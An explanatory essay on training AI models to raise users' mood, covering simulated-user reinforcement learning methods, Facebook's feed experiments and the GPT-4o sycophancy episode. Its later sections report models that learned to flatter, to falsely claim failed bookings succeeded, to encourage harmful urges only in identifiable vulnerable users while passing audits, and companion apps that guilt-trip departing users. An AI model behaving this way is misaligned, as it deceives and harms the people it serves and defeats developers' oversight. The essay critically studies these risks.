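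Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, raised a worry about fixing the standard at the start. Nobody would want today's world run on the prejudices of past centuries, so the AI would have to relearn people's values periodically. Carroll and colleagues reply to this kind of proposal that relearning may come too late, because a person the system has already changed may endorse the change. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, was still asking how present people would rate futures in which their values had changed.

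### When is optimising a proxy harmless?

An imperfect score does not always lead to disaster. If a mood rating is always exactly one point too high, it still puts every option in the right order, so the system does the right thing. Wahi uses this kind of error as an example of a harmless one.

Ranking outcomes roughly correctly isn't always enough, because the result of helping is often uncertain. Suppose the company contacts the man a month later and asks only whether he feels better, the same or worse, scored +1, 0 and −1. The benefit claim has a 40% chance of lifting his mood by 3 points, so it scores 0.4 on average. A daily compliment that reliably lifts his mood by 0.2 points scores 1. This scoring ranks better above worse, but it favors small, certain gains over large, uncertain ones because it ignores how much his mood improves.

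A toy case from Wahi bears on whether developers could stay safe by optimising only a little. It has five possible outputs, each with a known probability, true quality and score. Their average true quality is 0.31. A system optimises by producing several drafts and keeping the one with the highest score.

In the first version, the score overrates two rare kinds of bad output. Picking the highest-scoring of eight drafts raises the average quality to 0.68, because the score is right about most outputs. With a hundred drafts, the rare bad outputs appear often enough to be picked, and quality falls to 0.29.

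In the second version, the score is too high for the most common output, which is worthless. Picking the higher-scoring of just two drafts then cuts the average quality from 0.31 to 0.18.

A limit on how far a system may move from its starting behavior gives only partial protection. Wahi shows that the extra overrating this movement causes is at most

M × √(d/2),

where M is the range of the score's errors and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the distribution of outputs has changed. In the second version M is 0.95, and choosing between two drafts gives a d of no more than 0.19, so the limit is about 0.30. The actual increase is 0.23. A small move can use up most of what the limit allows if it happens to go in a bad direction.

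Molecular smiley faces belong with the first version, because they are so far from anything a chat assistant can do that mild optimisation would never produce them. Soothing probably belongs with the second. Comforting words are among the first things a chatbot produces when someone is upset, so even light pressure towards a higher mood score will favour them. Keeping optimisation weak is therefore a reasonable answer to Yudkowsky's scenario, but it is a poor way to protect the man with the rent.

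A richer measure would help him more. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* argues that a wellbeing measure with several components would rule out some of the perverse solutions, including the paralysed smiles, but that others could remain. In the rent example, suppose the company still takes his mood at the end of the chat and adds a bonus of *b* points if he later clears his arrears. Helping now earns 0.5 + 0.4*b*, which beats soothing when *b* is above 3.75 and the joke when *b* is above 5. Unlike a joke, a payday loan would also clear the arrears, but it would leave him with a worse debt that the score doesn't include.

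Wang and Huang (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. If quality has more dimensions than the score covers, an AI system that has limited resources and responds to the score will put too little effort into what the score leaves out. The result builds on work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones their employer can measure. Wang and Huang explain sycophancy in a similar way, since human raters may give pleasing answers more credit, relative to accurate ones, than the developer would want.

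The theorem shows that there is a loss, but not that it is large. Suppose an assistant has ten turns to divide between comfort and practical help, and each is worth the square root of the turns spent on it. The score measures only comfort. The best split is five turns each, for a total value of 4.47. In Wang and Huang's model, an assistant driven half by the score and half by the developer's real goal spends eight turns on comfort and two on practical help. The total is then 4.24, a loss of 5%, which many companies would accept. If the score accounts for 90% of what drives the assistant, it spends a tenth of a turn on practical help and the loss is 23%.

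The proof also assumes that each kind of quality depends only on the effort spent on it. That isn't quite true if comforting the man also helps him get through the form.

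## What do language models learn when they are rewarded for a user's mood?

Researchers were already rewarding language models for users' positive feelings in 2019. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on recorded conversations with people. The rewards included a program's score for how positive the person's messages were, the length of the conversation and how often the person typed laughter.

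In the same year, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for writing cheerful text, rather than for making users cheerful. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), they had people pick the most positive continuation of a passage and built a reward from those choices. During one run, a coding error flipped the sign of the reward. That would normally produce gibberish, but a second flipped sign kept the text fluent, so the model learned to write coherent text that people would rate lowest. The researchers were asleep during the run, and the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, which the instructions had told people to mark very low.

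A third case is only an anecdote. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post by a writer known as janus, relays an account of an OpenAI model trained too hard for positive sentiment. The model's stories ended at a wedding party however they began. At least once, it inserted a section break and began a new story about a wedding.

A model writing a story can make it happier on its own, for example by adding a wedding, but a chatbot rewarded for a user's mood needs someone to react to it many thousands of times. Later researchers used simulated people to provide these reactions.

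### How one reply earns a reward

In Tencent's RLVER, released in July 2025, the reward is a simulated user's emotion score at the end of the chat. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with no special preparation for emotional support. They wrote 500 scenarios for training and 100 for testing.

Suppose the man with the rent arrears is one of these simulated users. A language model first generates his name, job, hobbies and way of talking, then the story of how he fell behind. His hidden intention might be to have someone listen. After each reply from the model in training, DeepSeek-V3, which plays him, answers a fixed list of questions: what the reply is meant to express, whether it fits his hidden intention, what goes through his mind and how he feels about it. The last answer is a number between −10 and +10, which changes his emotion score. His next message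 reflects the new score, and once the score reaches 100 he says thank you and goodbye.

Wang and colleagues call these rewards "verifiable", a term from training in mathematics, where a program can check an answer against a known solution. Simulated feelings have no such solution. Checking the written reasons behind each score helps to catch absurd scores, but a plausible score could still be wrong, and there is no real person whose feelings would reveal the error.

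The score is also narrower than its name suggests. The instructions to the simulated user define it as "whether the character enjoys and is engaged in the current dialogue", along with how positive the character's behaviour is. The score could therefore rise for a user who enjoys talking about his eviction but feels no better about being evicted.

### More empathy, little advice

Training raised the model's average score on the test scenarios from 13.3 to 79.2. The share of chats in which the simulated user reached the top score rose from 2% to 42%, and the share that ended very badly fell from 76% to 9%. At the time, Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4 on the same test. The trained model's score on a set of mathematics problems fell only slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6.

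DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so some of the gain could come from learning to write replies that DeepSeek-V3 in particular scores highly. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran the same benchmark with three newer models as judges. RLVER scored 46.5, 53.1 and 65.0, against 9.1, 7.6 and 31.9 for the untrained model. These gains are between half and 70% of the gain measured with DeepSeek-V3. The judges' scales may not match exactly, but the model clearly learned something that other judges also reward.

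Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to label the strategies in the model's replies over the course of training. Praise became more common. In the best version, which wrote out its reasoning before each reply, the frequency score for "deep empathy" rose from 0.8 to 6.53. The score for advice specific to the person's situation stayed below 1.1 in every training run, and analysis of the problem also stayed rare.

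They also placed the models on a scale from −5 (solution-oriented) to +5 (empathy-oriented). The untrained model started at −4.50. The best version reached +4.08, and a version trained with a different algorithm reached +3.92. A language model assigned these scores after reading summaries of the conversations, so the decimals mean little, but a shift across almost the whole scale is hard to explain as noise.

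"Deep empathy" is a broad category that includes restating a person's problem, guessing at a wish they haven't expressed, and telling a similar story about oneself. In one example from the labelling instructions, the helper recalls a low period in the last year of high school, spent partly crying under a quilt. A language model would have to invent such a memory. The trained model may not have written anything like this example, but the reward formula contains no penalty for doing so.

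### Two readings of the shift

Wang and colleagues see the change as progress from shallow solutions to "genuine empathy", and they describe advice and problem analysis as "low-effort shortcuts" that the reward discouraged. They have some evidence for this. At the start of training, replies with advice lowered the simulated user's emotion score by about 4 points on average. By the end, advice raised the score in the best version of the model. That version still gave advice rarely, but apparently at better moments.

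A language model also graded each version on five skills from 1 to 5, and every trained version scored higher than the untrained model on all five, including "solution crafting". A version that replied without writing out its reasoning first scored highest on that skill, at 3.77. Mood training therefore doesn't necessarily make a model worse at suggesting things to do.

But the grading guide sets a low bar for a solution. One of its examples of a 4 is inviting the user to do one small thing that might help them feel slightly better right now, like making a cup of hot tea, so a model could get a 4 from the man who is behind on his rent without mentioning the rent.

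The choice of scenarios explains part of the shortage of advice. Only 58 of the 500 simulated users want advice that would help them overcome their difficulties. Under the instructions for writing their stories, a character should also pursue the hidden intention "rather than seeking specific advice". A model trained with these simulated users will learn to hold back advice.

The scenarios can't fully explain why the model favoured empathy. Another 192 simulated users want someone to analyse the problem, explain other people's behaviour or guide them in reflecting on their own. Together with the 58, exactly half of the users want help with thinking or acting. The other half want praise, empathy, a listener or agreement that they did nothing wrong. One possible reason for the preference, given in an appendix, is that a simulated user may respond well to general encouragement even when it doesn't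 address what that user wants. If encouragement earns some reward from nearly everyone and analysis does so from half, the model is more likely to be rewarded for encouragement.

Wang and colleagues also built a stricter simulated user, which accepted 33% of the strategies offered to it instead of 52%, but this did not fix the problem. The best model trained with it scored only 66.4 on the original test, and its skill at crafting solutions declined. They think this happened because most of these chats never reached the point where the user would welcome a suggestion.

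### A user with no life outside the chat

The simulated man exists only while the chat lasts. His arrears are a few sentences in a background story, and no reply can change them. If the assistant drafts a perfect claim for housing support, nobody submits it and no money arrives a month later. The reward for helping him therefore depends only on how pleased he is, within the next few turns, to hear about the help.

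RLVER therefore cannot reward an improvement in a person's life. A more accurate emotion score would not fix this, because even a perfect score would measure the simulated man's feelings only until the end of the chat.

The language model playing the man was trained on a great deal of text about how people react to useful help, so he may be pleased with a plan because it would work. In that case, the score partly reflects how much the plan would help him later, which may be why well-timed advice came to raise emotion in training. But the same simulated man may be just as pleased with a confident plan built on a benefit he doesn't qualify for. A real man would find out and come back angry. Training on real users' approval can pick up some of that anger, though it has other problems.

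The argument is about what the reward can detect, and it doesn't prove that the trained model would neglect a real tenant. A model can keep its practical skills even if training never rewards them. To test whether a mood reward damages practical help, researchers need a task with an outcome they can check.

### When somebody needs a booking

*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* provides such a test, using simulated users who have emotions and want information or a booking. A conversation succeeds if the assistant finds something that meets the user's requirements, gives the requested information and makes any booking the user wants. The researchers could therefore change the reward and measure happiness and success separately, over 3,000 simulated conversations for each system.

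| Reward used in training | Tasks completed | User sentiment (−1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 54.7% | 0.342 |
| Sentiment only | 49.0% | 0.404 |
| Task success only | 56.9% | 0.339 |
| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 |

When sentiment was the only reward, the simulated users became happier but got less done, a drop of 5.7 percentage points. This is more than four times the standard error of about 1.3 points, so chance variation between conversations is unlikely to explain it. The assistant also left out or invented more details, raising its error rate from 1.50% to 2.19%. The researchers suggest that a reply can please the simulated user even when its information is incomplete or made up.

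This is close to what the man's case would suggest, but it held for only one of the two language models the researchers tried. With Phi-3.5-mini in place of Llama-3.2-3B, the sentiment reward raised task success from 47.5% to 49.8%. The researchers guess that different models exploit the same reward in different ways. A developer therefore can't assume that a mood reward will harm task success, or that it won't.

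Adding a reward for task success removed the harm. The version with both rewards completed slightly more tasks than the version rewarded for success alone, but the 1.1-point gap is within the margin of error. The sentiment reward may have made the assistant more pleasant without making it more useful.

Bookings are unusually easy to score. *EmoLLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses dialogues that include medical consultations and technical support, which often have no simple check for success. Its reward combines a reply's predicted effect on the user's feelings with a language model's judgement of whether the reply is factually reliable. This guards against pleasing falsehoods that the model can detect, but the reward doesn't measure whether a patient got better.

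### Changing the reward from turn to turn

Later designs respond to a different complaint about RLVER, that people need different things at different points in a conversation. The man may want comfort first and a plan ten minutes later. Huang and colleagues' method, CARE, generates a new marking scheme for every turn, dividing the weight among three kinds of empathy. Affective empathy means recognising and accepting the user's feelings, cognitive empathy means clarifying or reframing the situation, and proactive empathy means strengthening the user's ability to act.

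A language model writes these schemes after training on about 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared. A second model marks each reply against the scheme, and the mark replaces RLVER's emotion score as the reward. In the paper's examples, when a user asks for concrete help with a practical problem, the scheme gives proactive empathy the most weight, which could benefit the man in arrears.

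On average, however, proactive empathy remained a minor part of the schemes. Affective empathy dominated the early turns, and cognitive empathy overtook it around the eighth turn. The people who compared replies may have contributed to this by undervaluing good plans, since they judged the replies without experiencing the results.

The trained model accordingly gave less advice than RLVER and did more reappraisal, which means helping users see their situation differently. The man, for example, could come to see his arrears as a shortfall he can recover from instead of a judgment on his character. That view may be both true and useful to him, but it changes how he feels about his circumstances without reducing what he owes.

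CARE outperformed RLVER even though its training never directly rewarded the simulated user's emotion. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, CARE scored 91.4 on the benchmark and RLVER scored 46.5. Fifteen annotators with psychology-related backgrounds chose CARE's reply 51.5% of the time, RLVER's 24.6% and a third method's 23.9%. So, at least among simulated users, directly rewarding mood was not the best way to raise it.

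Huang and colleagues warn that an adaptive reward can make a system more persuasive as well as more supportive, and they recommend monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance. They score three kinds of empathy, but they don't separately score whether the system refrains from trying to change what a user thinks or feels.

### NeMo's two rewards

*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method called NeMo, which gives the simulated user two separate scores and uses them as rewards. One is for emotional relief and the other is for "cognitive growth", which covers how the user understands the problem and plans to deal with it.

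The weight on each depends on how agitated the user is. Each simulated user has a curve in the shape of a hill, with arousal along the bottom. The cognitive weight is the height of the curve at the user's current arousal, divided by the height of the peak, and the emotional weight is whatever remains:

w_emo = 1 − w_cog

A panicking or lethargic user counts as mostly needing comfort, and a moderately alert one as ready to think. In a sample conversation, the cognitive weight rises from 0.20 to 0.76 as the user calms down and starts asking practical questions.

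Bo and colleagues tested NeMo and RLVER on their own simulated users, starting from the same small Qwen model:

| Model | Emotional score | Cognitive score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.1 | 56.7 |
| RLVER | 74.0 | 59.8 |
| NeMo, after imitation only | 82.6 | 64.4 |
| NeMo, after reinforcement learning | 88.9 | 69.3 |

In the RLVER row, rewarding mood raised the emotional score by about 13 points and the cognitive score by only 3, which fits the idea that a model learns what it is rewarded for. On a second group of simulated users, with different curves, RLVER's cognitive score was nearly 10 points above the untrained model's, so the first result may overstate the imbalance between emotional and cognitive gains.

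NeMo beat RLVER by 14.9 points on emotion and 9.5 on cognition, but NeMo had trained on this simulator and RLVER hadn't. On two simulators built by other teams, NeMo led on cognition by 3.8 and 9.6 points. Four student annotators who compared whole conversations also preferred NeMo on most questions.

Most of NeMo's improvement came before it was trained with any reward. A stronger language model, which had access to the simulated users' hidden needs, rewrote NeMo's replies, and NeMo learned to imitate the rewrites that fitted those needs. When the two scores are averaged, imitation accounts for 14.6 of the 20.2 points gained over the untrained model, and reinforcement learning accounts for the other 5.6.

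### Does the second reward protect the first user?

NeMo combines two rewards that can conflict. If both scores rise or both fall, it weights them according to the user's current needs. If one rises and the other falls, it gives each a weight of one half. Bo and colleagues say the equal weights are meant to prevent improvement in one dimension from compensating for harm in the other.

Suppose a reply soothes the man so well that he decides to stop worrying about the landlord's letters. His emotional score rises by 0.8 and his cognitive score falls by 0.2. NeMo's reward is

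0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3

Under this rule, soothing earns a positive reward whenever the emotional gain is larger than the cognitive loss, so the gain can still compensate for the harm. An appendix describes the aim more modestly, as limiting the imbalance that the need weights can cause.

It does that in one direction. If the man mostly needs comfort, with weights of 0.8 for emotion and 0.2 for cognition, the need weights alone would give this reply a reward of 0.60, and the rule halves it to 0.30. But if he mostly needs help with thinking and the weights are reversed, the need weights alone would give it 0.16 − 0.16 = 0, and the rule raises that to 0.30.

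That can change which reply gets the higher reward. Suppose a second reply helps him work out what to do, raising his emotional score by 0.1 and his cognitive score by 0.3. Because both scores rise, the need weights apply, and when he mostly needs to think, the reward is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26. NeMo's training compares several replies to the same message and favours those with higher rewards, so it would favour the reply that talked him out of opening his post. If any cognitive loss ruled a reply out, training would favour the second reply instead.

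These numbers are made up, and such cases may be uncommon in practice. In Bo and colleagues' experiments, the rule scored 79.1 on average, compared with 74.5 for equal weights throughout and 72.8 for need weights throughout. A version trained only on emotional rewards did better than one trained only on cognitive rewards. Comfort and clear thinking often go together, at least in these simulated people.

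The larger limitation is that cognitive growth is itself a simulated state of mind. The simulator stores the user's thoughts as text, with one part on how the user sees the problem and another on what the user intends to do. In one published example, the user is worried about a young person who has been avoiding school and now won't leave home. After a helpful reply, the stored thoughts include the idea of looking back over their recent exchanges for patterns, and the cognitive score rises from 42 to 43. It reaches 58 by the last turn that Bo and colleagues describe. By then the user has a plan, but nobody has tried it and the young person still hasn't left home.

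Still, a plan is closer to action than a mood is, and a simulator that includes questions about plans can at least detect when comfort has discouraged someone from making one. An outside safety judge gave 97.8% of NeMo's replies at least 4 out of 5. The lowest-scoring reply went to someone who had become afraid of going to work because of constant scrutiny of their clothes. NeMo acknowledged the feeling, suggested a few deep breaths and offered to keep listening. It did not ask who was doing this or what the person could do about it.

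### How far ahead is long-term?

NeMo is also designed to credit replies for their delayed effects. After each reply, the simulator plays out the next few turns and measures how much the user's scores have changed. Bo and colleagues tried one, two and three turns. Two worked best, because one turn missed slower effects and three made it harder to separate a reply's effects from those of later replies.

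*EIBench* offers similar evidence. Rewarding a small model only for the simulated user's state at the end of the conversation raised its average score from −22.4 to −4.9. When the training also gave each reply credit for its immediate effect, the score reached +22.4. Quick feedback is easier to learn from. This gives developers a practical reason to favor rewards for immediate effects over rewards for anything that takes a month, even if they have no wish to manipulate people.

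The mathematics doesn't offer much reassurance about short horizons. *EmoLLM* includes a standard bound on what a system can miss by looking only *n* steps ahead:

error ≤ γⁿ × R_max / (1 − γ)

Here R_max is the largest reward in a single step, and γ is the fraction of a reward's value that remains after each step of delay. The largest possible total reward is R_max / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and two steps, the system could misjudge a reply by up to 81% of that total. The actual error may be far smaller, but the bound doesn't guarantee that. Looking more steps ahead tightens the bound, but each step is only another turn of the chat, and the man's claim won't reach the council however many turns there are.

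### Pressure, and the simulator's own taste

The simulated users so far have mostly wanted support, but *EIBench* also includes users who push back. Its 2,222 scenarios cover comforting someone, building rapport, repairing trust after the assistant's own mistake, and holding a boundary while the user presses against it. Each conversation starts at a score of 0, with +100 for a realistic good outcome and −100 for a clear breakdown. The score depends equally on how upset the user is and how willing they are to engage.

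All 15 models in the test scored below zero on holding boundaries, even though the best reached +56.5 on comforting. In the sampled conversations, some models refused rigidly and others wrote long, polite replies that missed the point. Newer models may do better. Training raised the small model's score on these scenarios from −21.4 to +0.2, while its comforting score rose from −43.3 to +43.5.

The scoring formula has no term for whether the boundary held. The assistant is meant to stay firm and kind, and a simulated user could in principle respect that. But giving in would often leave the user calmer and friendlier too, and the formula alone doesn't distinguish the two responses. This is a difficult case for a mood target because the right answer may leave the user annoyed.

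A model can also rank higher when it simulates the users itself. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Max simulated the users, it placed third of the 15 models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro placed tenth. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulated them, it placed second and Qwen3-Max placed eleventh. Without those self-ratings, the two rankings agreed closely (correlation 0.93).

People agreed with the simulators less closely. A ranking based on more than 4,000 human comparisons correlated at 0.82 with one simulator's ranking and 0.70 with the other's. Two of Google's Gemini models, which were in the middle of the simulators' rankings, took the top two places in the human one. The researchers think annotators liked how Gemini sided with the user, using phrases about working things out together, which seemed to count for less in the simulators' scores.

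The small model kept most of its improvement when the simulator changed. It improved by 40 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not used in its training, compared with 45 with Qwen3-Max. Its final score was lower with DeepSeek-V4-Pro mainly in the scenarios about comfort and rapport, by 9.1 and 8.2 points. The researchers suggest that the two simulators may weigh warmth differently, and some of the warmth the model learned was evidently specific to Qwen3-Max.

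## What happened when products were tuned on users' reactions?

Companies adjusted products to real users' reactions long before anyone trained a chatbot on a simulated person's mood. Most of these reactions, such as clicks, ratings and return visits, are easy to collect, but few measure feelings. A thumbs-up records approval of a reply, and engagement figures record how much people use a product. Both can rise while people feel worse, so these cases are only indirect evidence about mood targets.

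### Hiding happy posts

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. The experiment, reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), tested for emotional contagion, the spread of feelings from one person to another, when people only read each other's words.

Facebook's software left out some friends' posts that contained a positive word for one group of users, and some that contained a negative word for another. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. For two control groups, the software left out a similar share of posts at random. A program then counted the positive and negative words in what the participants wrote, but nobody asked them how they felt.

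When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose slightly. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The effect sizes ranged from 0.001 to 0.02, and even 0.2 is considered small. The average participant wrote fewer than 200 words that week, so the largest change was roughly one fewer positive word for every five or six people. Kramer and colleagues pointed out that at Facebook's scale even the smallest effect would mean hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

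It is less clear that anyone's mood changed. Kramer and colleagues argue that imitation alone can't explain why people who saw fewer negative posts also wrote more positive words. But people may adjust their tone to suit those around them without feeling any different, and counting words can't rule that out.

The dispute afterwards was mostly about consent. The researchers said users had consented by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they signed up. Cornell University, where two of them were based, had decided that its ethics rules for research on people didn't apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma (2014) defended the journal's decision to publish and noted that the US rules on consent did not bind a private company. He was still concerned that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles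 of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

Facebook used text sentiment as a measure of the experiment's result, not as a target. The experiment shows that a company can shift this measure by choosing what people read. It is weak evidence of how far a chatbot could shift it, since a chatbot writes directly to the user and can adapt every sentence.

### Five likes for an angry face

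People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote about 3% fewer words. A company that wants its users to post more therefore has a reason to show them emotional material. By 2017, Facebook was worried that people were posting less.

Facebook had recently added five reactions to the "like" button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017, its post-ranking software counted each of these as five likes, according to Merrill and Oremus's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021), a Washington Post investigation based on internal documents. The company believed that posts with many reactions kept people engaged. The formula therefore favored posts that provoked strong feelings, whether pleasant or unpleasant.

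A click on "angry" was also hard to interpret. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, once encouraged users to click it to show that they disliked something, even though the click made the software more likely to show similar posts.

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed giving anger less weight than love, but Facebook dropped the plan at the last minute. In 2020 it cut the weight of all five reactions to one and a half likes. That September it cut anger's weight to zero and raised love and sadness to two likes. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and they were as active as before, so there is no sign that rewarding anger had benefited the company. However, Merrill and Oremus don't explain how the data scientists measured these effects, and Facebook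 changed other weights at about the same time.

Critics thought the Post had overemphasized anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* stressed that all five reactions had the same weight, and Reason (2021) pointed out that users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times. With 63 billion likes a week, and each reaction worth five likes, "angry" would supply less than 2% of the combined points from "like," "love" and "angry."

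Facebook does not seem to have set out to enrage its users, but its software ranked individual posts and counted each angry reaction as much as five likes. Anyone who could reliably provoke anger could exploit this, and Facebook's own research found political figures doing so.

Users clicked on emotions, but the products treated those clicks as a signal of engagement. A target that rewards pleasant feelings wouldn't repeat this mistake. It could still make the more general mistake of letting a reaction that makes up a tiny share of the total decide which posts do well.

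### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Users can approve of a reply that worsens their mood. Someone who is furious with a colleague may give a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees the colleague is impossible, and be angrier after reading it. A mood score might therefore have counted against some of the replies described above.

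OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

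A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 1, the honest reply has the higher total as long as approval's weight is below 0.5. If approval's weight starts at zero and each of three changes adds 0.2, any one change leaves the honest reply ahead, but all three raise the weight to 0.6 and put the flattering reply ahead. OpenAI gave no figures for how much each real change contributed.

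None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, so they missed the problem. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. The group liked the new version, but the comparison relied partly on the same thumbs ratings used in training, so it was likely to share the ratings' bias. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

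Press accounts suggest a stronger warning and a second signal, how often users returned. In a New York Times investigation that Khaleej Times republished as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that users of the winning version were more likely to return daily. According to a summary by the technology site The Decoder, return rates had become a key measure of success, and the team responsible for the model's tone warned against the release. If these accounts are right, users' approval shaped the model during training, and engagement then helped OpenAI choose which version to release.

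OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. That August, it listed reduced sycophancy among the advances in its GPT-5 system card, and in October it added a test for emotional reliance.

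Some users had become attached to the agreeable model. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, they protested that its successor was cold. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used GPT-4o daily. They were a small minority who had chosen to stay with it, so their loyalty is weak evidence about users in general. But a company guided only by its keenest users' reactions would have kept the model.

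Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the episode as reward hacking. That fits the training, but people at OpenAI chose the signal and then overrode the testers' doubts. Of the cases here, this comes closest to training on a mood target, because the model was trained by reinforcement learning on real people's responses at enormous scale. But a thumbs-up rates only one reply and doesn't record how the person was doing afterwards.

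### Learning whom to mislead

OpenAI withdrew its update within days, so nobody learned what further training on approval would have done. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already tried something similar with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that almost always behaved well because of its safety training. In each round, the model talked to the users, other language models gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made replies like the approved ones more likely.

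The study used four settings. In the therapy setting, a user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, violence or theft, and approves of replies that support the urge. The model learned to encourage the urge and even to advise the user on how to act on it. In the political setting, it learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

In the booking setting, the user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails and only the model can see the error. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or sometimes to try to talk them out of the trip. Similarly, if the assistant helping the man with the rent arrears submitted a claim for housing support, got an error message and told him everything was fine, he would be pleased until the money failed to arrive.

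In the last setting, the user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Users who go ahead have a good experience and give later replies higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic, since it assumes harmful choices are always pleasant in the short run.

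The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and it also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. A model can be expected to learn to give bad advice if every simulated user rewards it, but real people in therapy often value hard truths. So Williams and colleagues ran the therapy setting again with two kinds of user. Most were independent and didn't reward harmful encouragement. The rest, as few as 2%, were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and rewarded such encouragement.

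The model learned to use users' background descriptions to identify the 2% who were vulnerable. It encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else sensible advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't say outright that a user was gullible. Treating the two groups differently earns the most approval because each group gets the responses it rewards.

Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The model trained with 2% vulnerable users also scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

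Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training. This made little difference to the therapy model's behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was.

The other remedy was to have a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out conversations it judged harmful before the model could learn from them. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that had passed. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model discouraged people from booking instead. Customers would eventually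 discover that a ticket didn't exist, but they might never suspect that the assistant's warnings about the weather in New York were connected to a software error.

The researchers also let one of the models write out private reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. This is weak evidence of intent, because such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But a developer who looked there for openly hostile plans would usually find none.

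The training signal was approval, all of it simulated. The experiment shows that if a few users reward a chatbot for encouraging them to use drugs, and the model can recognise those users, training can teach it to encourage them. It doesn't show how many real people would reward this. The targeting should carry over to mood scores, because a soothing lie could raise some people's ratings and lower others'.

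### "You're leaving already?"

Engagement is easier to count than approval because users don't have to press a button. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. In three sets of records, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations.

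The researchers tested six apps with 200 conversations each. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Five of the apps gave manipulative replies to 374 of the 1,000 farewells they received. The companion might complain that the user was leaving too soon, say that it needed them, or pretend to grab them by the arm. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 31% for Replika and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

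This doesn't show that anyone trained the apps to behave this way. Their makers do have a motive to keep people talking, because the apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising. De Freitas and colleagues take Flourish's record as a sign that a product's purpose matters, but Flourish is only one app. In three of the others, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random, and some of these may have been written to be clingy.

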